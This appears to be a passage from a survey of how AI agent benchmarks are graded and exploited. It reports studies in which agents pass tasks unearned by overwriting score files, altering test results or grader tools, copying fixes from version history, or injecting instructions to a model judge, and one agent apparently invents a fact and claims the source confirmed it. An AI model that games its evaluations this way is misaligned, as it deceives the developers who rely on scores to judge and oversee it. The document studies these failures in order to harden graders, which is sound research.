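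Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe the team's tool, BenchJack, and apply it to ten benchmarks. BenchJack guides a coding agent through three stages:

1. It maps how the benchmark grades a run, including every point where the agent's output reaches the grader.
2. It searches for eight known kinds of flaw and lists each one with its location and severity.
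3. It writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks, then tests and improves it.

The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure. It may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits passed nearly every task on nine of the ten benchmarks. AgentBench was the only one where they passed fewer than 90% of tasks, so the pass rate on OSWorld had risen from 73% in April to at least 90% in the paper a month later.

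In the WebArena exploit, a stand-in model played the agent and also answered the requests meant for the language model that judges some answers. Using a separate judge would prevent this exploit, though WebArena had other weaknesses too.

### Altered evidence, altered tools and found answers

Most of the damage came from a few design flaws that affected every task in a benchmark. The two most common were running the grader in the same environment as the agent and relying on output the agent could influence. The table gives the main flaw that Wang and colleagues assigned to each benchmark and sorts the benchmarks by what that flaw lets an agent do.

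| Benchmark | Main flaw | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | Answers within reach, loose text matching | Find the answers |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Answers within reach, gaps in the scoring rules | Find the answers |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Grader trusts output the agent can influence | Alter the stored evidence |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | Shared environment, trusted output | Alter the stored score |
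| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Trusted output, and in Pro a shared environment | Alter the grader's tools |
| Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench (command line and coding) | Shared environment | Alter the grader's tools |
| NetArena and AgentBench (networks and mixed tasks) | Grader runs the agent's text as code | Alter the grader itself |

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes a bug in real software, and the grader runs tests on the result. The tests run in the same container as the agent's code, so that code can change the reported outcomes. FrontierSWE's grader reads the score from a file that the agent can write to. Changing the test outcomes or the score file is an alteration in the same sense as forging a label on a screen, because the stored result no longer depends on whether the software works.

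An agent that finds the answers may pass a check with a correct result, so this problem differs from a blind spot, a misreading or an alteration. Epoch AI points out that an OSWorld agent could, in the extreme, find the benchmark's data online and download the file that a task is supposed to produce. The file on the machine would then be exactly what the user asked for, but the pass would not be evidence that the agent can edit a spreadsheet. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done this.

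### Passes that agents did not earn

The Berkeley audit measured what benchmarks allow, which may be far more than ordinary agents attempt. But some agents do exploit these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the software's stored version history.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for such behaviour in 3,810 passing runs. The runs came from five benchmarks of programming, tool use and professional work, which didn't include OSWorld or WebArena. They call a pass unearned if the run doesn't demonstrate the ability that the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record contains direct evidence on three points:

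- Mechanism: the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- Intent: it knowingly chose to do so, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- Relevance to the grade: the act affected the verdict or was meant to.

The remaining unearned passes suggest that the check was too weak. In one violation, an agent that had to write a test file fetched the original from a public website, asked for its "verbatim" source and reused the details. In another run, the agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the task's criteria required an existing one. Nothing suggests that this agent was trying to get around the check.

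A third agent had to look something up in an online list. The page returned only the opening words of the article, but the agent stated an item's exact rank and said the article confirmed it. The agent had probably invented the rank, but Luo and colleagues didn't count this as a violation because they found no evidence that the claim exploited a known weakness in the grading.

After a violation, the developers need to close off whatever the agent used, but if the check was weak, they need to improve its criteria. The table shows how much the balance between the two varied on SWE-bench Pro. It gives shares of passed tasks, restricted to those that allow a comparison between models from the same company.

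| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks, but GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes came mostly from weak checks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came mostly from exploitation. Most violations on this benchmark involved reading the solution in the version history.

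Fable 5.1 passed 51% of the 70 tasks, while Fable 5 passed 74%. Among the tasks in the comparison, Fable 5.1 failed 13 that Fable 5 had passed, but Fable 5 had passed 12 of those through violations. Fable 5.1's lower score therefore doesn't imply that it is worse at programming.

Luo and colleagues don't credit the drop in violations to better alignment, because the test conditions weren't uniform and some agents may have had less access to the version history or the internet. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%.

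Language models made these classifications from the records, and a second model challenged each first verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, partly because one label was much more common than the other. They agreed on the exact category in 31 runs, and the automated classification matched their label in all 31. This is a small test, given that the method has to infer intent from a record.

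### Errors that need no exploit

Checks also produce wrong results when nobody tries to fool them. The 300 or so reports that led to OSWorld-Verified included many such cases. XLANG Lab found that some agents failed because their spreadsheet formulas differed from the reference formulas, even though they were equivalent. Another task was to set a custom background in a code editor. The developers had marked it impossible because the editor had no such setting, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

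Other errors came from setting up the machine. In one task, a script moves the cursor to the ninth line of a document, and the agent is then asked to insert a picture there. If the word processor hadn't finished loading, the script's keystrokes could miss the document, and the agent would start from the wrong position.

The repairs didn't remove all such errors. Epoch AI reviewed a version released after OSWorld-Verified and still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. They went in both directions:

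- A car-rental task gives only the dates, but the check also requires noon as the time for both pickup and return.
- A task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%. The check accepts any lower value, even an unreadable 10%.
- A task asks for a calculated price. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI's calculation gives 25.27.

Many other instructions were ambiguous. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether that task was fair, so the error rate they found is partly a matter of judgment. The developers had also changed about 10% of the instructions since July 2025, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

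Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures, using two language models and two groups of human reviewers, and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. The agent had succeeded in 16 of these runs, and the task was broken in the other 7. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Success wrongly rejected | Broken task |
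|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |

WorkArena's checks, which read records in a business application, did best. But with only 24 runs, the true error rate could be above 10%. The sample also contained no passes, so it gives no estimate of how often these checks accept failed runs.

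The two language-model reviewers identified 14 and 10 of the wrongly rejected successes with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. A record of what the agent saw can therefore expose mistakes in a check that reads the stored state.

### Successes that rules miss

AgentRewardBench directly compares official checks, model judges and experts. Lù and colleagues found that 83.8% of the runs that passed the official checks were real successes, a higher share than for any model judge they tested. But only 55.9% of all real successes passed the checks.

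One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The check rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

The percentages that Lù and colleagues report for WebArena correspond to the following counts, out of 119 successful and 191 failed runs.

| | Official check | GPT-4o judge |
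|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 64 (54%) | 106 (89%) |
| Failures passed | 17 (9%) | 45 (24%) |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 72 | 58 |
| Precision | 79% | 70% |

The judge made fewer errors overall than the official check, but it passed more than twice as many failed runs. The judge would give a better estimate of how many tasks the agents completed, while the official check would be safer for choosing runs to train on.

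The official check also undercounted some agents' successes much more than others'. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 30.8%, while the experts put it at 55.1%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 25.6% and 42.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap was only about 4 points. As a result, the check ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The GPT-4o judge made the same mistake for the opposite reason.

### The 71 disputed verdicts

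Wan and colleagues compared rule-based checks with a more recent judge, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex judged about 1,000 recorded runs from OmniGUIRewardBench, whose labels come from rule-based checks, and disagreed with the rule on 71 of them. A person then reviewed those 71 runs without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with Codex on 48 (68%) and with the rule on 23.

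This is good evidence that Codex was right more often than the rules when the two disagreed. They agreed on about 93% of the runs, so it doesn't mean that the rules are usually wrong. If the reviewer was always right, the rules were wrong in about 5% of all runs and Codex in about 2%, not counting errors that both made.

The comparison may also favour Codex, because a person working from the recording can miss the same hidden failures as the judge. The judge in this test was not SeekJudge, which runs on a much smaller model.

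### Replacing the checks or repairing them

Wan and colleagues conclude that model judges should replace rules. They argue that a rule can't list every acceptable result, that each application needs its own code for reading its data, and that stored answers go out of date. A rule that names a company's chief executive, for example, becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. The disputed verdicts support this view, as do the many successes that official checks miss. Better models have also made judges more accurate since the AgentRewardBench tests.

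On that benchmark, SeekJudge's trained 9-billion-parameter model recognised 79.2% of successes, compared with 55.9% for the official checks, but its precision was lower, at 74.2% compared with 83.8%. Training an agent on a judge's verdicts can make the judge's false positives more common, as happened with CUAJudge.

On the other reading, the problem is how developers isolate graders and write tasks, both of which they can fix. Dong and colleagues recommend that developers make each check test exactly what the instruction says and accept every valid solution, and that they try it on both correct and incorrect results. Some of this work is becoming cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for inconsistencies in a benchmark's materials. It found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, and an audit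 of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

Wang and colleagues tested whether repairs last by using BenchJack to search for new exploits after each round of fixes by a coding agent. The first fixes stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found others. After three rounds, it could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and it could exploit fewer than 10% in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Many tasks in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified remained exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs that don't separate the agent from the grader, so those benchmarks need a redesign.

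A result of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. Luo and colleagues show why a repair should be tested with new attempts by an agent as well as with the old exploit. In one task, they removed a hidden solution from the version history, and the old exploit stopped working. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed that copy, they ran another set of attempts, in which one passed honestly and none accessed the hidden material.

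Repairs can also make a task much harder. In a robot-modelling task, three models all downloaded an existing description of the robot from the internet. After Luo and colleagues blocked network access, only one of nine new attempts passed, but it solved the task honestly.

WorkArena is the strongest case for repair, since Dong and colleagues found no wrongly rejected successes there. Its tasks suit this kind of check because they leave specific records. The official check was less accurate on WorkArena++, which adds longer tasks in the same business software. Lù and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 18.4% according to experts but 8.1% according to the official check. OSWorld's history suggests that repair can be slow, since about 10% of its tasks still had serious errors after the OSWorld-Verified repairs.

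Isolation and model judges mostly address different faults. A model judge can accept a full sentence about Acadia National Park, which isolation would not achieve. But if an agent copies the reference file onto the desktop, a judge that looks only at the result will find a correct file and pass the run. Replacing the rule with a model also doesn't stop an agent from altering the files or test results that the judge reads. A model judge may even add a vulnerability. WebArena's judge receives the agent's answer with nothing to separate it from the grading instructions, so an agent can put instructions to the judge in its answer.

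## Trials of graders that inspect the machine after the run

In several recent systems, a model explores the machine after the agent stops and chooses which files, databases and screens to read. The model can adapt to each task, as a judge of recorded runs can, but it can also open files, which such a judge can't. A fixed script can open files too, but it checks only what its author thought of. The most detailed trial is of VeriCUA, the October 2026 system in which Sun and colleagues separate "attested" from "asserted" evidence.

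### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

If the agent in the note example had worked on a phone, VeriCUA would proceed as follows:

1. It inspects the phone before deciding what to check. It looks through the relevant apps and folders and reads the structure of their databases, which tells it where the notes app keeps its notes.
2. It writes requirements, such as "the note gives the time as 4 pm" and "the change is saved". Every mandatory requirement must follow from the user's instruction. The folder it found is only a place to look, so a note saved in another valid place can still pass.
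3. It writes checks for each mandatory requirement, if possible two that use different sources. Some read the screen, and others use code to read files, databases or settings.
4. It runs the checks and looks further wherever a requirement is still open.
5. Fixed rules combine the findings into a pass, a fail or an abstention.

Each finding has to cite a query that the system ran, and the system labels the result by the type of query, so the model can't decide what counts as good evidence. A screenshot from before an action is only asserted evidence, like the agent's closing message, because it shows at most what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can't establish whether a requirement was met.

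VeriCUA also separates persistent reads from volatile ones. Files, database rows and stored settings are persistent. The current screen, the list of interface elements and the clipboard are volatile, because their contents may vanish when an app closes. One persistent, attested read can establish a requirement, but a volatile read can only support it. To refute a requirement, VeriCUA needs two separate reads that agree. VeriCUA passes a run if every mandatory requirement is established, fails it if any is refuted, and otherwise abstains.

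In the note example, a fresh screenshot showing 4 pm is attested but volatile, so it can't establish that the change was saved. The file still contains 3 pm. VeriCUA would fail the run if a second read confirmed this, perhaps by showing that the file was last modified before the run.

These labels describe what VeriCUA read, regardless of who could have written it, so a log file that the agent forged would still count as attested and persistent.

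### Three clips for one video

One AndroidWorld task required a single video. The agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. A screenshot judge and an automatically written script both passed the run. VeriCUA failed it after reading the phone's media store, the database where Android lists photos and recordings.

The grader had to check the right requirement as well as read the database, since a check for whether a video exists would also have passed. VeriCUA's instructions treat numbers in the task as exact, so "one video" means exactly one new video. VeriCUA also records the phone's storage before the run so it can tell new items from old ones.

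Checking stored data can also correct a false failure. In another case, an agent had to queue items for playback in a given order. The screenshot judge and the script both marked the run as failed, but the app's database showed the right order.

### False positives beside those of a screenshot judge

Sun and colleagues compared the three graders on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark that uses scientific desktop software. All the graders and agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checks.

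| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures passed: screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failures passed: written script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failures passed: VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes passed: screenshot judge | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Successes passed: written script | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| Successes passed: VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
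| Runs on which VeriCUA abstained | 18% | 22% | 30% |

On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA passed the same share of successes as the judge and about a fifth as many failures. Abstentions count as fails here, which by itself lowers the false positive rate, but if that were the whole explanation, VeriCUA should also have missed many more successes than the judge.

On AndroidWorld, the difference is only about 3 wrong passes against 6, among roughly 40 failed runs. The evidence is stronger on OSWorld (28 against 56, out of about 201) and ScienceBoard (7 against 32, out of about 129). The screenshot judge was also weak, because it saw only the final screenshot and answered in one word. A larger Gemini model raised its accuracy on AndroidWorld by 1.3 points and VeriCUA's by 1.4, so the gap stayed about the same.

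The reference labels also limit the comparison. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could read every store that the official check could. If an agent had altered one of those stores, both could have passed the run, and VeriCUA's verdict would appear in the table as correct. The agents also hadn't trained against VeriCUA's verdicts.

### More decisions, the same false positives

On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA with only its screen tools. It wrongly passed 3 of 41 failed runs, the same number as when it could also read files and databases. But it recognised only 19 of the 33 successes, compared with 29 when it had that access, and it decided 45% of the runs instead of 82%.

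The evidence rules therefore seem to have kept false positives low in both versions, because a run can't pass until evidence confirms that it succeeded. Access to stored data let VeriCUA confirm successes that couldn't be confirmed from the screen. A cautious grader without that access might pass just as few failed runs, but it would leave more than half of the runs undecided.

Screen evidence still helped in tests that combined several VeriCUA passes over the same saved state. Adding a pass that looked at screenshots and image files improved agreement more than repeating the same kind of pass did.

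### The audit of suspected label errors

Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Sun and colleagues examined 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena and found 81 where VeriCUA's verdict differed from the official one. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without access to either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the official check on 20, and reached no clear verdict on 10. Of the 57 OSWorld runs in this group, it agreed with VeriCUA on 37.

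This doesn't establish 51 label errors, because both models could have missed hidden failures that the official checks caught by reading files. In this part of the study, VeriCUA had only the recordings, and the second model had even less, just the agent's log and at most ten screenshots.

The researchers attributed about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives in the live OSWorld trial to errors in the official check. Removing those runs would reduce VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The screenshot judge may have passed some of the same runs, but even if it passed all 18, removing them would still leave its false positive rate at about 21%.

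### Verifiers that click through the applications

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, VAGEN, that has more freedom than VeriCUA. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots. It examines the machine only after that, by running commands or using the applications itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

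People labeled the runs, so the results don't depend only on official checks. On OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with the human labels 92.9% of the time but with the official scripts only 83.1%. The published rates imply that VAGEN passed about 11% of failed runs, compared with 25% for ZeroGUI's judge, which reads only screenshots. For a weaker agent, the rates were about 5% and 10%. Inspecting the machine roughly halved false positives, as it did for VeriCUA on OSWorld.

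Using the applications helped VAGEN more than running commands did. Its agreement with the official scripts fell from 83.1% to 79.4% when it couldn't use the applications, but only to 82.0% when it couldn't run commands. This doesn't contradict the VeriCUA result, because VeriCUA's screen tools show only what the agent left open, while VAGEN can navigate to the settings page or order list that holds the answer.

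A verifier's clicks can also change the state it is checking. If the agent left a note unsaved and the verifier closes the editor, a save dialog may appear, and clicking "Save" would complete the agent's task. Cui and colleagues limit VAGEN to read-only actions when they run several checks in sequence on one machine, but not when they run a single check. VeriCUA accepts only queries from a fixed list and compares the stored data before and after its reads.

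VAGEN improved on *ProRe* (2025), in which one model plans what to inspect and a second agent carries out the plan. *ProRe* agreed with the human labels 87.3% of the time. Cui and colleagues report that its planner, which never sees the machine, can plan to inspect things that aren't there. They also used both systems as training rewards. Training with VAGEN's reward raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on OSWorld from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than training with *ProRe*'s.

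Another verifier, also called VeriCUA, learns from experience what to inspect. In *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to choose the checks and decide when to stop, while a separate model operates the computer. On OSWorld, the verifier's agreement with the official checks was 74.1% without inspection and 82.0% with up to two rounds of it. Naming the place to look helped: a check that mentioned the right options menu took two steps, while one that named only the setting took nine and failed to find it.

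The training method rewards a correct verdict more if the verifier reaches it without inspecting the machine. While an agent trained on its verdicts, the verifier apparently inspected only about 4% of runs. That saves time, but the verifier decides which runs to inspect by reading a record that the agent helped to write, so a convincing record could keep it from inspecting the machine. The spot checks described in the theory section deter alteration only if the agent can't influence which runs are checked.

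### Checkers that a model writes in advance

A cheaper approach is to have a model write one checking script per task and reuse it for every run. The first VeriCUA trial tested such scripts, which passed 17–26% of failed runs. They were worst at rejecting false completion claims on ScienceBoard, where a script written without first exploring the software could look for data in the wrong place.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks. They tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted 21–70% of valid ones. The acceptance rate averaged 28% on tasks judged by the state of an environment and 79% on tasks judged by the functions an agent called.

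Most of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. One bank task allowed the agent to look up a customer's past disputes. The checker's list of permitted actions omitted this harmless query, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions that used it. The model that wrote the checker had tested it, but the test solution also omitted the query, and the model never confirmed that a complete valid solution passed.

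Carrying out the task first can prevent this. In one software setup, Claude Opus 4.8 performed a shop exchange itself and recorded the result. Its checker accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. In another setup, the same model relied on an exchange it had never completed successfully, and its checker accepted none of the valid solutions.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. The checkers that Veritas wrote rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but also more than half of the reference solutions. Such a checker adds few bad examples to a training set, but it can leave an agent with almost no successes to learn from.

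*OpenComputer* (2026) reduces the new code each task needs by building a set of inspection functions for each application. These functions can read a browser's bookmarks, a document's contents or a program's preferences, and the system tests and repairs them before any task uses them. The drawback is that every application needs its own set.

### SmartSnap: evidence that the agent selects

*SmartSnap* (2025) has the agent collect the evidence. After finishing a phone task, the agent submits a few of its actions, each with the observation that followed. The judge sees only this selection and the agent's final message, and must assume that anything not shown did not happen.

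The agent may take extra steps to produce better evidence. For example, after installing a browser extension, it can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar, because a closed installation dialog proves little. A small penalty for each item of evidence keeps the number low, and agents submitted about 1.5 items on average.

The system supplies the recorded observations, so the agent can't rewrite them in its message, but it can still choose which ones to leave out. In the three-clip case, an agent could submit the moment when it recorded the first clip, and the judge would have no reason to suspect the other two. The rule against assumptions covers missing proof of success, so it wouldn't catch an agent that left out proof of failure.

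With this method, Qwen3-8B's success rate on AndroidLab, a set of phone tasks, rose from 10.1% to 36.2%. Fine-tuning on example runs alone raised it to 26.8%. A language model scored these results by reading the whole run rather than by checking the phone's stored data. Training used a different judge, so tricks that Qwen3-8B learned for fooling that judge are less likely to work on this one, but both could miss the same errors.

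### When to read, and which source

A grader that inspects the machine after the agent stops can see effects that appeared only at the end, and a saved snapshot lets several graders examine the same state. In the AndroidWorld trial, restoring a snapshot took about 15 seconds and one VeriCUA inspection took about 100 seconds. An inspection used about 39,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the automatically written script. Cui and colleagues found snapshots of full virtual machines too slow and large to restore for every repeated check. A snapshot also leaves out anything stored on another company's servers, and it doesn't show whether the agent asked permission before acting.

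Comparing the snapshot with the state before the run keeps a grader from giving credit for old data. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates practice tasks for computer-use agents, checks can count only the database rows added during the run. Otherwise, the project notes, an old row can satisfy the check when a task asks the agent to save something to a list that already exists. The grader needs a record of the state before the run, and someone has to decide which changes matter, because applications also update their own data.

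For some tasks, the running system is a better source than a stored file. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests coding agents on long chains of software changes, including upgrades of old web applications. Its grader starts the upgraded application and gets the framework version from it, because the file that lists the version could differ from what the application runs. In an early version of another check, an agent could pass by changing the settings to turn off warnings about outdated code. The grader now captures those warnings inside the running program.

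This is consistent with VeriCUA's preference for persistent reads, because the two graders check different things. VeriCUA's grader reads the file to check that the note survives after the editor closes, while the upgrade grader has to start the application to check that it runs on the new version. Starting an application takes longer than reading a file, and it means running the agent's code, which the grader must treat as possibly hostile.

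### Keeping the grader and its sources out of reach

*Multi-step SWE* copies the agent's work to a separate container for grading, where the agent's code runs without permission to read the expected outputs or write the score. This addresses the weakness behind many of the exploits in the Berkeley audit. The developers also attacked their own graders before release. In one attack, a background process started by the agent's code overwrote the file containing the score, so the score is now sent through a channel that the code can't write to.

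In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separation on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told Claude Opus 5 to cheat but gave it no hints. It cheated successfully at least once on 87% of the tasks with the original graders, 47% after separation, and 18% after repeated rounds of attack and repair. Success rates for honest attempts hardly changed. But when the attacker could read the grader's code, separation alone made almost no difference, so the code should stay hidden along with the answers.

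Separation doesn't make the copied files trustworthy. If the grader copies a whole folder, it may also copy tools or test results that the agent has tampered with. The designer therefore has to list which files the grader needs, but if the list is too short, the grader will reject honest solutions that put their work elsewhere.

The best sources of evidence are those the agent can affect only by doing the task. One example is the change log on Sahu and Pandey's replica websites, since an agent that uses only the pages can't add an order to the log without placing it. An agent with full control of a desktop can edit any local file, so the grader needs to use a record from outside the machine, such as a server's log, or recompute the result from the agent's work.

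### Claims as leads, and abstaining when they lead nowhere

In *Multi-step SWE*, agents often reported a step as complete without naming any shortcoming. The grader failed 57% of those steps, compared with 65% of all steps, so such a report was only weak evidence that the step had succeeded. An agent's claims are more useful for deciding what to check. If an agent says it set a savings goal of $20,000, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* looks up the stored goal and compares the numbers. It rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

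Each such check requires a query, and some claims concern nothing the grader can read. VeriCUA abstains in those cases, as it did on 18–30% of runs in its trial. It agreed with the official checks on 89–95% of the rest. A developer can send the undecided runs to a person or drop them from the training data. Counting them as failures, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does with unresolved requirements, is simpler but penalises honest work that leaves no trace. During training, it could also teach an agent to put effort into proof that the user doesn't need, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe.

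An abstention rule works only if the grader detects that evidence is missing. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that received the text and tables of a financial memo but not its charts. The judge wrote that it couldn't verify the charts' data but marked those items correct anyway.

### Testing the checker on faulty work

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI used coding models to write 603 checkers for office tasks, and every checker gave full marks to the reference answer. They then changed the most important number in the deliverable for each of 38 tasks. No checker failed the altered document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13, the checker detected the wrong number, but it was one of many items scored, so the score fell by at most 10.7%.

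These results suggest that developers should test each checker on deliberately faulty work and confirm that the score drops. They should also make getting the essential facts right a condition of passing, so that good formatting can't compensate for a wrong total.

Faulty examples can only show that a checker is too lenient. A checker that rejects everything would pass this test, so Yin and colleagues also include valid solutions that differ from the reference. Their collection averages about 22 solutions per task, which take considerable work to produce and check. Even then, a checker may fail on a kind of error that nobody thought to include.

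### Live websites and closed software

All the inspections of stored data described here needed access that the researchers had arranged. VeriCUA, for example, had full administrator rights on the AndroidWorld phone. Few companies would give a grader that access to their live systems. Hu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60–80% of business workflows run in software that can be accessed only through its screens.

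A grader can do better than read the agent's last screenshot by signing in from a clean browser and opening the order page, much as VAGEN does. The page then comes from the company's server, not from a window the agent may have altered. Like the robot that drops an object to find out whether it was holding one, the grader acts to reveal a hidden fact. But it needs the user's account, sees only what the company displays, and can't reset the site if it clicks the wrong thing.

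Replica sites such as those of Sahu and Pandey avoid these problems for training and testing, but a check that works on the replica does not show whether an agent's order went through on the real site.
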